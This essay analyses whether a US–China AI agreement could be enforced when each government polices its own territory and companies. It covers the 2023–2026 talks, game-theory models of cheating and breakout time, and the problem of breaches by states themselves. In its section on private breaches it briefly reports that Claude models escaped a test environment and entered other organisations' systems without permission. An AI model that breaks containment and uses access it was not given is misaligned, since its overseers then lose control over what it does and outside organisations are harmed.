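# Could a US–China agreement on AI be enforced if each side polices its own region?

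## What have the United States and China agreed on AI so far?

American companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, Chinese companies build the closest rivals, and most of the world's large AI data centres are in the United States or China. The two countries' leaders discussed AI near San Francisco in November 2023, and their governments held the first official talks on it in May 2024. The leaders discussed it again at summits in Lima, Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. These meetings have produced no treaty, but they have produced a sentence about nuclear weapons, a recurring dialogue, a plan for a channel through which the two governments would warn each other of AI incidents, and some spoken remarks about guardrails and military AI.

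American officials differ over how far the United States leads China in AI. In April 2026 Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary and later the lead American negotiator on AI, put the lead at three to six months, the Miami Herald reported. A month later President Donald Trump told Fox News that the United States was leading "by a lot", according to a transcript in *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, from the technology-policy newsletter Geopolitechs. The gap looks wider in hardware. The best chip that China can buy under licence is the H200, a second-tier chip from the American company Nvidia, and Bessent, hardly a neutral judge, guessed in November that China's own chips were "probably many years behind", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

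The dangers the two governments name partly overlap. In May, Bessent wanted to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Anthropic had just shown Mythos, a model that is good at finding weaknesses in software, and Bessent expected similar advances from OpenAI and Google. President Xi Jinping speaks more generally of security risks and of keeping AI under human control. In a text from the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University in Beijing, Chinese scholars warn more concretely that one power could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation, and that AI could put biological weapons within reach of small groups. But each side also fears the other. Bessent has called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers use them, and Beijing objects to American limits on the chips it can buy.

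### Some terms

An *accord* is any agreement between the two governments on AI, from a joint statement to a binding treaty. *Verification* means gathering and judging evidence on whether the other side is keeping an accord. *Enforcement* means responding to a breach. If China promised to test its models for knowledge of biological weapons before releasing them, American efforts to find out whether the tests took place would be verification, and whatever Washington did on learning that they had not would be enforcement. Courts and police handle enforcement inside a country, but the United States and China have no *common enforcer*, meaning an authority above both parties that can judge a breach and compel a remedy.

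Almost every proposal for an accord uses three terms. *Compute* is the computing power that trains and runs AI, most of which comes from specialised chips in data centres. A *frontier model* is among the most capable models of its time. An *open-weight model* is a model whose developer publishes its trained parameters, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone with enough hardware can run or alter it. No government can recall such a model once people have copied it.

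Researchers use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks, but since September 2026 the Trump administration has used "Super Intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, including chatbots. When American officials speak of a US–China agreement on super intelligence, they mean an agreement on AI in general.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

President Joe Biden and Xi agreed at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023 that their governments should talk about AI, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. According to Geopolitechs, the officials issued no joint statement, started no project and wrote no rules. The Americans described the talks as candid and constructive, and the Chinese described them as in-depth, professional and constructive. The Americans also raised concerns about the misuse of AI, "including by China",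 and the Chinese protested against restrictions on their AI industry.

The White House National Security Council and the State Department led the US delegation to the talks. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led China's, supported by ministries with technical expertise. From this, Geopolitechs infers that Beijing treated the talks mainly as a way to steady the whole relationship, while Washington wanted a narrower channel for security risks. The two also disagreed about where rules should come from. China wanted the United Nations at the centre, with standards based on broad consensus. The United States did not endorse that, and was wary even of the words "rules" and "standards".

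Six months later, at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed the need for humans to keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, according to a White House statement that diplomats still cite. Geopolitechs describes this as the first time the two countries' leaders had formally confirmed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike by itself.

The Lima sentence comes closer than anything else the two governments have put in writing since 2024 to limiting what either may do with AI. The limit is modest, because the sentence affirms a need rather than promising an action. It also leaves "control" undefined, so it is debatable whether an officer who has four minutes to approve a computer's recommendation is in control. Agreeing to it required little of either government, since neither had announced any wish to hand launch decisions to a machine.

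The talks then stopped. After Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration showed little interest in reviving them, and AI dealings between the two governments were mostly about chip exports. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without an official dialogue.

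### Beijing, May 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. On 19 May, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced that the two leaders had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) by Xinhua, China's state news agency. The White House had made no such announcement by then, and Americans learned of the plan from television.

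Trump and Bessent gave somewhat different accounts of the talks. Trump told Fox News that the leaders had discussed guardrails and that some might follow, but that it was hard to propose them while the two countries were competing. Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two sides would set up a "protocol" on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting the most powerful models. According to The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, he also doubted that there would be any discussion if China were in the lead, and described the aim as putting in "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" and then rolling those out to the world. Guo, by contrast, had spoken of two powers working together for the common welfare of humanity.

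Bessent's remark about the lead deserves some weight. If Washington talks because it is ahead, then its reason for talking could weaken as the gap closes, and by Bessent's own estimate the gap was a matter of months. (One could also argue the reverse: a country that is losing its lead has more to gain from limits on its rival. Bessent did not take that line.)

Two months later, the governments had not settled the agenda or the participants. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political exchanges and was still deciding which ministries to send.

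### Washington, September 2026

The dialogue opened in New York in the week of Xi's state visit, as part of the eighth round of the two countries' trade negotiations. Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, the heads of the two trade teams, led it, according to a state television report in Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called it the "first dialogue" on AI. It was the first under the trade mechanism, but the two countries had already held AI talks in Geneva two years earlier. China had asked for technical talks, but trade negotiators led the session. That may help the dialogue survive, because both governments want the trade talks to continue. It also means either side can give up progress on AI in exchange for concessions on tariffs or soybeans.

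At that session the Americans proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that involve national security, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). The leaders accepted a version of the idea, and the two governments published their accounts within hours of each other on 25 and 26 September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" to "exchange views on risks and benefits", and "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese State Council's text is almost the same sentence for sentence, with "AI" in place of "SI".

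The American and Chinese texts differ in small ways. The American text put the next exchange "by November 2026", the Chinese text "in November 2026". *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House claimed the two sides had agreed to refer to AI as "super intelligence". Neither the Chinese government's text nor *Urgent* (2026), Xinhua's bulletin on the deal, used the term. The name itself matters little, but the White House announced a point of agreement that the Chinese government did not act on in public the next day.

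The incident channel is the most practical result of the summits, but its terms are almost entirely undefined. Some people likened it to the "red telephone" of the Cold War. Berkowitz pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would warrant a call or what notice each side would owe the other. Public descriptions of the channel's scope have also changed. The American proposal covered incidents related to national security, the September texts covered "SI incidents" or "AI incidents" without qualification, and by 10 November Bessent was describing a direct line for "serious incidents", a phrase that appears in ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes could find no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*,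 2026).

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had proposed a longer process to the UN Security Council that same week. He wanted to start with small agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then build ways for governments to verify one another's commitments, and then set up a global alert system. Washington and Beijing have started with the alerts and have so far skipped the first two steps. There is a case for that order, since a warning can prevent a panic even between governments that have promised each other nothing. But each government still chooses what to tell the other.

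### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met again for about an hour on 19 November, on the sidelines of the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, Washington had tightened its controls on AI chips. Bessent had told an audience in New York that the two sides would exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, and that the dialogue would help to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

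What the leaders agreed depends on whose account one reads. There are three.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that Trump told NBC the two leaders thought it good to have at least "minimum guardrails", but had not discussed what the phrase meant. BigGo Finance is a news aggregator retelling another outlet's interview, so the exact words are less certain than those of the September texts. The lack of a definition matters most, and it is consistent with the rest of the record.

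The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (ed. Xiong, 2026), mentions no guardrails. In it, Xi urges the two countries to communicate and coordinate more closely against the security risks of AI and to "ensure that AI always remains under human control", while Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The leaders agreed to map out an action plan for the relationship as a whole rather than for AI specifically.

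The third account contains the strongest claim. Bessent said on CNBC the next day that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The Xinhua report doesn't mention this commitment, unless one reads it into Xi's general line about human control. Bessent also worded the commitment three different ways in a few sentences, as AsiaOne quotes them: humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes", AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions", and "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

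These are different rules. A drone that picks its own target in a small skirmish would breach the first but not the third, provided a person had ordered the wider operation. People have been involved in launching almost every military operation in history, so the third version forbids very little. A government accused of breaking the agreement could cite whichever version it had followed. Udinmwen (2026) observed on 28 November, in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

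It is unclear whether the dialogue round due in November took place. EconoTimes still treated it as pending on 17 November. On 24 November, a photo caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion article on what the two countries should discuss next, said the governments had set the next round for November. The caption was restating the September agreement, so it is weak evidence either way. The American phrase "next exchange" is also loose enough that officials could count the conversation in Shenzhen as that exchange. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

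### Does any of it bind?

In international law a treaty is a written agreement by which states intend to bind themselves, whatever title they give it. By that test the record contains no treaty on AI. The table takes each commitment in turn. (Geneva is missing because the talks there produced none.)

| Commitment | Where it appears | Binding? | Can the other side check it? | Consequence for breach |
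|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control over the use of nuclear weapons (Lima, 2024) | White House announcement | No | Hardly; both states keep their nuclear command systems secret | None |
| AI dialogue (Beijing and Washington, 2026) | Statements by both governments | No | Yes; officials meet or they do not | None |
| Incident channel (Washington, 2026) | Statements by both governments | No | In part; each side can test the line, but no published rule tells it what to report | None |
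| "Minimum guardrails" (Shenzhen, 2026) | Trump's interview | No | No; the leaders left the term undefined | None |
| Humans in military AI decisions (Shenzhen, 2026) | Bessent's interview | No | Hardly; the wording varies and the systems are secret | None |

Only the promise to keep talking is easy to check. The commitments that would restrain a military or a company are vague, or concern things that neither state will show the other, or both.

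The official texts do not support reports on several websites that the two countries signed a binding AI pact in 2026. Neither September statement mentions a signature on an AI document, an obligation to limit any system, an inspection or a penalty. The verbs they use are "establish" and "exchange views". Trump also admitted in November that the guardrails had no definition, which would be strange if he had signed a binding set two months earlier. A secret agreement is conceivable, but nobody could cite it as a public one. The two sides did agree to sign a memorandum of understanding, but it concerns crisis communications between their armed forces, according to the Associated Press in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). A careless reader could confuse it with the AI dialogue. Loose wording in sound reporting may have added to the confusion, since Berkowitz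 also calls the dialogue a "pact".

### Two attitudes to global rules

Throughout this period, Trump's public position was that AI needs no new international rules. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later, on the morning of his summit with Xi, he posted that super intelligence would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China felt the same. Roytburg compared this with Xi's statement a few hours later, standing next to Trump at the White House, that the two countries had the capability and the responsibility to keep the development of AI "always under human control". In Shenzhen, on the day of the talk about minimum guardrails, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation that would control or suppress the technology and that it would not be allowed, according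 to BigGo Finance. A very low minimum would be consistent with both the talk of guardrails and his opposition to strong regulation.

Beijing presents itself as the party that wants rules. According to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026), Guo restated on 28 September that the United Nations should play the central role in governing AI and that China was willing to keep talking to Washington. China had also launched its own World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July, with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy. It is harder to tell how much restraint Beijing would accept for itself. Xi's statements call for communication and coordination but name no limit on any Chinese system, and Beijing gives up nothing by making them while Washington refuses to negotiate a limit.

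The two governments are closer on enforcement than their speeches suggest. On the morning of the September summit, Trump wrote "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the US Department of Justice, which prosecutes people and companies under American law. Xi and Guo asked for coordination and a central place for the United Nations, but neither asked in these statements for a body that could judge China or the United States in breach and compel a remedy. Each government would police AI under its own law, and the other would have to trust its account of the result or check for itself.

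## How can an agreement hold when no one stands above the parties?

Governments keep many promises that nobody could force them to keep. For decades the United States and the Soviet Union left each other's spy satellites alone, though no court would have punished either for shooting one down. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, suggests that each side held back because the other could have retaliated in kind. In a *self-enforcing agreement* like this, each party keeps its promise because breaking it would leave that party worse off, given how the other would respond.

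### The arithmetic of cheating

Suppose the United States and China agree to hold back some kind of AI development that both consider dangerous. Every year, each government either complies or cheats in secret. Game theorists usually model this kind of choice as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by cheating, whatever the other does, although both would do better if both complied than if both cheated. The payoffs below are only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real ones.

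| What happens in a given year | Payoff to a government |
|---|---|
| It cheats unseen while the other complies (T) | 5 |
| Both comply (R) | 3 |
| Both race openly (P) | 1 |
| It complies while the other cheats | 0 |

If the governments had to choose only once, both would cheat. A government that cheats gets 5 instead of 3 if its rival complies, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival also cheats. Each would end up with 1, when each could have had 3 by complying.

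Repetition changes the choice, because a government that cheats this year can lose the deal next year. Let d be the weight that a government gives to next year's payoff compared with this year's, so that d = 0.9 means a payoff one year away counts nine-tenths as much as the same payoff today. Complying for ever is then worth R + dR + d²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − d). A government that cheats gets T each year until the other side reacts, k years later. After that the deal is dead, both sides race, and the cheat gets P every year. That is worth (T(1 − dᵏ) + Pdᵏ)/(1 − d). Comparing the two sums, compliance pays when

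dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the payoffs in the table, the right-hand side is 2/4, or 0.5. The patience a government needs then depends on how fast the other side reacts.

| Time until the other side reacts (k) | Smallest d at which compliance pays |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 0.06 |
| 1 year | 0.50 |
| 2 years | 0.71 |
| 4 years | 0.84 |

Even a government that hardly cares about next year will comply if the reaction comes within three months, but only a patient one will if it takes four years. Fearon derives the same condition in continuous time, where the delay includes the time taken to respond as well as to detect. So a government that spots a breach at once and then argues about it for a year is no better off than one that takes a year to find it.

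How the gains are split also matters. Suppose the accord is worth 4 a year to one side and 2 to the other. The side that gets 2 has more to gain from cheating, so it needs a d of 0.75 rather than 0.50 when the reaction takes a year. Fearon also finds that lopsided deals are harder to enforce, except when the side with the worse terms would suffer badly without a deal. An accord that mainly spread American practices, as Bessent wanted, would therefore be hard to sustain unless Beijing expected to do badly in an open race.

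### When one breach could win for good

The calculation so far assumes that the injured side can still retaliate. Fearon points out, in a footnote on civil wars, that the injured side may be unable to, because a faction that takes power may use it to eliminate its opponents or weaken them permanently. Many people who worry about an AI race have a similar fear, that the first country to reach superintelligence (in the researchers' sense) could disarm or dominate the other.

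In the example, let q be the chance that a side that cheats wins for good before the other side finds out, and let V be the total value of that victory to the winner. Take d = 0.9 and k = 1. Complying forever is worth 3/0.1, or 30. A side that cheats and fails to win gets 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, for a total value of 14. The expected value of cheating is 14 + (V − 14)q, so complying is at least as good as cheating if this is no more than 30.

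If victory is worth 100 (V = 100), the deal holds only if the chance that cheating leads to victory (q) stays below about 0.19. If V is 50, the deal can hold with q as high as 0.44. If V is 30 or less, even a government that is certain to win gains nothing by cheating, because victory is worth no more than the deal.

V depends heavily on how dangerous leaders think superintelligence is. Suppose they value a superintelligence that obeys them at 100, but see a 50% chance that it would escape their control and leave them with nothing. Then V is 50. If they put the chance of losing control at 70%, V is 30 and they have no reason to cheat, even though the chips, satellites and inspectors are the same.

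Each government must also believe that the other sees the danger. If Beijing thought that superintelligence would destroy whoever built it, but suspected that Washington disagreed, Beijing would expect Washington to cheat and might not sign. Reassurance matters more than punishment in what game theorists call a *stag hunt*, a game in which each player would gladly comply if it could count on the other. The name comes from hunters who can catch a stag only together and are tempted to settle for a hare.

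Aarne and Petrie (2025) make a similar calculation for AI in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a study of AI chips with built-in devices for checking or enforcing rules. They set the value of cooperation at 1 and the value of losing the race, or of a catastrophe, at 0. Winning is worth U, an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe with probability p, and the first side to cheat has a chance w of winning if there is no catastrophe. The deal is stable when U × (1 − p) × w is less than 1. With U at 1.5 and p at 10%, cheating is the better choice only if w exceeds about 74%. Raising U to 2 lowers that threshold to 56%.

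The 10% comes loosely from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. No survey stands behind U, and the result is very sensitive to it. There is also a slip in the paper. It gives 1/U as the level of p above which racing never pays, but its own inequality implies 1 − 1/U. For a state that values victory at ten times the value of cooperation, that is the difference between a 10% chance of catastrophe and a 90% chance. (Aarne and Petrie acknowledge another problem, which is that states would probably rather lose to a human rival than to a machine. Allowing for this would make cheating somewhat more tempting.)

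Beliefs about the danger of AI can change quickly. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) expect that an AI-enabled terrorist attack, a near miss or clear experimental evidence could create a consensus about risks that are now disputed. They cite the cooperation that followed the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001. This seems plausible, but a scare can also push a government to arm. The Soviet Union rapidly built up its missile force in the years after the Cuban crisis.

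### Breakout time

*Breakout time* is the time from the start of a breach to an advantage the other side can no longer undo. Nuclear specialists use the term more narrowly, for the time a country would need to produce enough material for one bomb. In the example above, breakout time largely determines q. If a secret AI project needs two years to produce a decisive advantage and the other side can find it and respond within one year, q is close to zero and the simple formula applies. If the project needs only six months, q may be large, and the deal depends on how much the governments fear the prize.

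So verification only has to catch the breaches that matter while there is still time to act. American officials reached the same view about Soviet missiles in the late 1970s. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) reports that the Carter administration took "adequate verification" to mean that the United States could identify significant evasions in time to respond effectively.

Nobody knows the breakout time for AI. Bessent's estimate that the United States led China by three to six months is only weak evidence. If he was right, a lead of that size has not allowed Washington to dictate terms to Beijing, so a breach that gained a few months would probably not have been decisive with the models of early 2026. But if later AI systems speed up AI research enough, a small lead could grow into a large one before the other side has finished debating the evidence of a breach.

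### Promises that need little enforcing

Some agreements involve no temptation to cheat. Once everyone in a country drives on the right, no driver gains by switching to the left. In these *coordination* problems, the difficulty is settling on one answer. Fearon gives air traffic control guidelines as an example of an agreement that more or less enforces itself.

Parts of the US–China incident channel need no enforcement. Both governments benefit if they use the same definition of an incident and know whom to call at any hour, and neither gains by secretly calling a different number. But a government whose own laboratory has lost control of a model might well prefer to keep quiet, so a duty to report one's own incidents needs some enforcement.

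Safeguards against terrorists fall in between. Neither Washington nor Beijing wants a small group to build a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. But testing a model costs money and delays its release, and each government may hope to leave the testing to the other. Baker and colleagues add that a country that takes precautions alone may put itself at a disadvantage and gain little safety, because terrorists could still get a dangerous model from the other country.

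Limits on what the two states themselves most want, such as more capable models or better military AI, create an enforcement problem because each state would prefer that only the other be bound.

### Which deal?

Scholars in the 1980s tended to classify international problems as either coordination problems or enforcement problems. Fearon objects that governments nearly always face both. The parties rank the many possible treaties on a subject differently, so they must first bargain over which one to adopt and then address whether it will be kept.

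Patience helps an agreement survive, but it also makes the agreement harder to reach. A government that expects to live with the terms for decades has good reason to hold out for better ones. Fearon models the bargaining as a contest in which each side waits for the other to give in. In one of his examples, the winner gains 20% more from the deal than the loser, and both sides discount the future by 10% a year. In the slowest outcome the model allows, they have a 63% chance of settling within a year, and the average wait is one year. If they discount the future by only 5% a year, his formula gives an average wait of two years.

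His main historical case is the early Cold War. In June 1955 John Foster Dulles, the US Secretary of State, wrote that the Soviet bloc could not match American military output indefinitely, and that the United States should not give up the bargaining power this brought without getting enough in return. Dulles knew the arms race was expensive but thought the United States would gain by waiting. An American official who believes, as Bessent does, that Chinese chips are many years behind could reason the same way about AI, as could a Chinese official who expects the gap to close.

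Fearon also predicts that when governments think no deal would be enforceable, they may discuss how to make monitoring possible, sign something vague for political reasons, or not bargain at all. The US–China record since 2023 looks a lot like this. The first months of a serious negotiation might look the same, so the resemblance proves little yet. A bitter dispute over the exact level of a limit would be stronger evidence of a real accord than the friendly statements of September, because governments rarely fight hard over a limit unless they expect it to bind them.

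### Do states keep treaties because treaties ask for little?

Most accounts of self-enforcing agreements rest on the fear of punishment. Chayes and Chayes, whose approach other scholars call the *managerial school*, think this fear receives too much attention. They assume that states generally mean to keep their treaties, though they admit that nobody can prove this assumption or its opposite statistically. Officials negotiate a treaty carefully because they expect it to constrain them, and once it is in force, complying becomes routine. Anyone inside the government who wants to break it has to persuade colleagues who are used to following it.

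On this view, most breaches come from unclear wording, a state's inability to do what it promised, or the time it takes to change an economy. The remedy is to talk, clarify the text and help the state that has fallen short. Chayes and Chayes also observe that treaties survive serious breaches. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory, but the Soviet Union built one at Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The United States protested for years and held up progress on later agreements, but it stayed in the treaty, and the Soviet Union eventually admitted the breach and agreed to remove the radar. In the arithmetic above, the treaty would have ended as soon as the United States detected the breach.

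Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accept that states generally comply with treaties but argue that this shows little about cooperation. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at school concerts, finds no more of them where the board has cut rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. She overlooks that the orchestras with less practice may have chosen easier pieces. States likewise tend to choose treaties they can keep.

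Downs and his co-authors propose measuring a treaty's *depth*, which is how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it takes a stronger threat to deter them. In their model of a trade agreement between two countries that start with tariffs of 100%, the threat of a two-period trade war can support a 5% cut in tariffs. Even the threat of a permanent trade war supports a cut of only about 37%, and no punishment available in the model can sustain a larger one.

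Downs and colleagues find the same pattern in practice. The first US–Soviet agreement on strategic missiles, in 1972, froze the number of land-based launchers at roughly what each side already had or was building. Its successor left room for the total number of warheads and bombs to grow by 50–70%. Trade rules, by contrast, became much more demanding in the 1990s, and governments made it easier to retaliate against violators at the same time. The deep missile cuts of the late 1980s and early 1990s fit the argument less well, because they had little formal enforcement. Downs and colleagues reply that the Soviet political system was changing so much that it is hard to say what it would have done without the treaties. None of this requires a common enforcer, and they suspect that the most effective enforcement is often what states do on their own.

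The managerial school responds to the charge of shallowness by arguing that a shallow agreement can deepen. Chayes and Chayes cite the ozone agreements. In 1985 governments promised only to cooperate on matters such as research. Two years later they agreed to halve their consumption of the main ozone-destroying chemicals, and by 1990 to phase them out. Downs and his colleagues doubt even this example, because they think producers were prepared to make most of the early cuts anyway.

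Downs and his colleagues have the better argument on the central point, and it applies to AI. The Lima sentence on nuclear weapons is a shallow commitment. Even if both governments keep it perfectly for twenty years, we will learn little about whether they would keep a limit on their best models.

But the managerial school is right about patience, as the example shows. Keep d at 0.9, and suppose that each year there is a one-in-ten chance that one side wrongly concludes the other has cheated and ends the deal for good. The value of complying falls from 30 to about 20.5. With V at 100, the deal then survives only if q is below about 0.08, down from 0.19. Investigating before retaliating avoids some of these mistakes but makes k longer. Washington could argue for years over Krasnoyarsk because one badly placed radar did not threaten the strategic balance, but it could not safely spend years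 arguing over a breach with a breakout time of six months.

### How well does the model fit AI?

The United States and China seem to be responding to the temptation of a prisoner's dilemma. Baker and colleagues report that by 2025, lawmakers in both countries seemed to be retreating from their more ambitious plans to regulate large-scale AI, partly because each country feared falling behind the other.

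The model's assumption that the same game repeats every year fits less well. A limit on computing power may mean little once developers can do the same work with fewer chips. Lowering d can account for this. If leaders weight next year at 0.9 but see a 30% chance that new technology will make the deal irrelevant by then, the effective weight is 0.9 × 0.7, or 0.63. That is enough if the other side reacts within a year, but not if it takes two. Fearon's analysis suggests a partial offset, since governments should settle faster when the deal will not matter for long. A two-year renewable accord might therefore be easier to reach than a permanent one, but each renewal would reopen the bargaining, and the side that had gained ground in the meantime would ask for more.

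The payoffs are also far less certain than in most uses of the model. Tariff negotiators have decades of trade figures, but nobody knows whether a decisive lead in AI is possible or what it would be worth. One government may see a prisoner's dilemma while the other sees a stag hunt, and each may misread the other's caution as a trick.

Trump must leave office in January 2029, while Xi faces no term limit. If both sides knew when a deal would end, each would plan to cheat in the last year, then in the year before that, and so on back to the start. Fearon doesn't think this matters much in practice, because the reasoning fails if the end date is even slightly uncertain, and an accord can outlive the president who made it. Short terms do still lower d. Chayes and Chayes would expect officials to keep following the rules whoever is in charge, but that habit forms around written obligations, and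 the US–China understandings on AI contain almost none.

Finally, the model treats each country as a single player that either complies or cheats. But companies build most frontier AI models, and a company can break a rule that its government wants to keep. Chayes and Chayes give an example from nuclear technology, which governments guard closely. The United States and West Germany both controlled its export, yet inspectors in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War found that Iraq's secret weapons programme had used suppliers in both countries.

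## What does it mean for each side to police its own region?

If the United States and China signed an agreement on AI, each government would have to enforce it on the people, companies and agencies under its authority. Most international commitments depend on this kind of *self-policing*, and much of it is routine. But "its own region" can mean at least three things, and under any of them, each government would also have to police its own soldiers and spies.

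A side's region can be its own territory, its companies, chips and cloud services wherever they operate, or a whole bloc of partner states, though those states have their own views about who should police them. Suppose a Beijing company rents American chips in a Malaysian data centre and uses them to train a model the agreement forbids. Neither side has to act if each is responsible only for its territory. If each is responsible for its companies and chips, both have a duty to act, but each may leave the job to the other.

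### How far does a government's power reach?

A government can send inspectors into a data centre inside its borders, cut off the electricity or arrest the manager. Abroad, it has to work through its own companies, as Washington did on a large scale in June 2026.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to Mythos and Fable, two of the world's most capable AI models. The requirement covered foreigners anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own staff, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Anthropic then withdrew the models from everyone, including Americans. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, as Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026). The official in charge of export controls later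 told Congress that other agencies had not reviewed the 12 June order and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026).

The legal basis for the order is doubtful. American rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* gives reasons to doubt that using a chatbot counts as a release. The user gets answers but never sees the model's parameters or source code. The department had also treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules. It could reply that foreign laboratories can train a copy on a model's answers (*distillation*). But the same rules exempt compiled software, even though a skilled engineer can reverse-engineer it. Unless Congress settles the point, an American promise to police American models abroad would depend on a legal argument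 that a court might reject.

Beijing has less control over Chinese models abroad, because many of them are open-weight. MacCarthy (2026), in *How the US and China Can Step Back*, cites an estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Beijing can punish a company for publishing such a model, but it cannot switch off copies already downloaded abroad. MacCarthy suggests that American authorities could require the websites and cloud companies that distribute open models to check that they have passed safety tests. China is also moving towards keeping its most capable models closed, which would allow Beijing to cut off foreign access to them.

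A workable agreement would probably divide responsibility by both territory and ownership. Each state could be responsible for training in its own territory, for the closed models that its companies run anywhere, and for the distribution of open models at home. The Malaysian data centre would still need a separate rule.

### Private, tolerated and ordered breaches

In a *private breach*, a company or a person breaks the accord against their government's wishes. Mishaps at American companies in 2026 suggest what one might look like. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and got into other organisations' systems without permission. No accord covered these cases, but nobody in Washington wanted them. Self-policing suits private breaches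 well because both governments want to stop them. It can fail only if the government responsible lacks the legal power or skilled staff.

In a *tolerated breach*, the government knows about the breach, or could easily find out, and lets it continue. China has not approved any American model for use in the country, and American companies do not officially serve users there. Chinese researchers use the models anyway, through overseas proxies, and MacCarthy reports that the authorities implicitly tolerate this. When the authorities came to see Anthropic's models as a channel for American surveillance, they told people to uninstall them. Apparently they could have acted earlier but had seen no reason to. An American administration could likewise tolerate a breach by not asking whether a favoured company had skipped its tests.

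Self-policing is weak against breaches that a government tolerates, because the government shares in the gains and can blame someone else. Under international law, a state is responsible for its own agencies and for people who act on its instructions, but not automatically for every company within its borders. The other side would first have to show that the government knew about the breach. Arguing over this takes time, and a slower response makes cheating more tempting.

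In an *ordered breach*, the government itself breaks the accord, for instance by having its army train a forbidden model in secret. Self-policing does nothing here, because the officials who would investigate work for the leaders who gave the order.

### What can Washington do at home?

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that set up a voluntary review of new models. The director of the US National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners". Trump stated that nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

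The law firm Jones Walker points out that the order does not define "trusted partners", so a developer largely controls when the 30 days begin. The firm also expects the most willing volunteers to be companies that already test their own models. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order provides no new money and leaves it unclear who will do some of the technical work. In August the government and the leading developers agreed on a framework for the reviews, but the White House is keeping it secret, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Chinese officials therefore cannot read the rules that American companies are supposed to follow.

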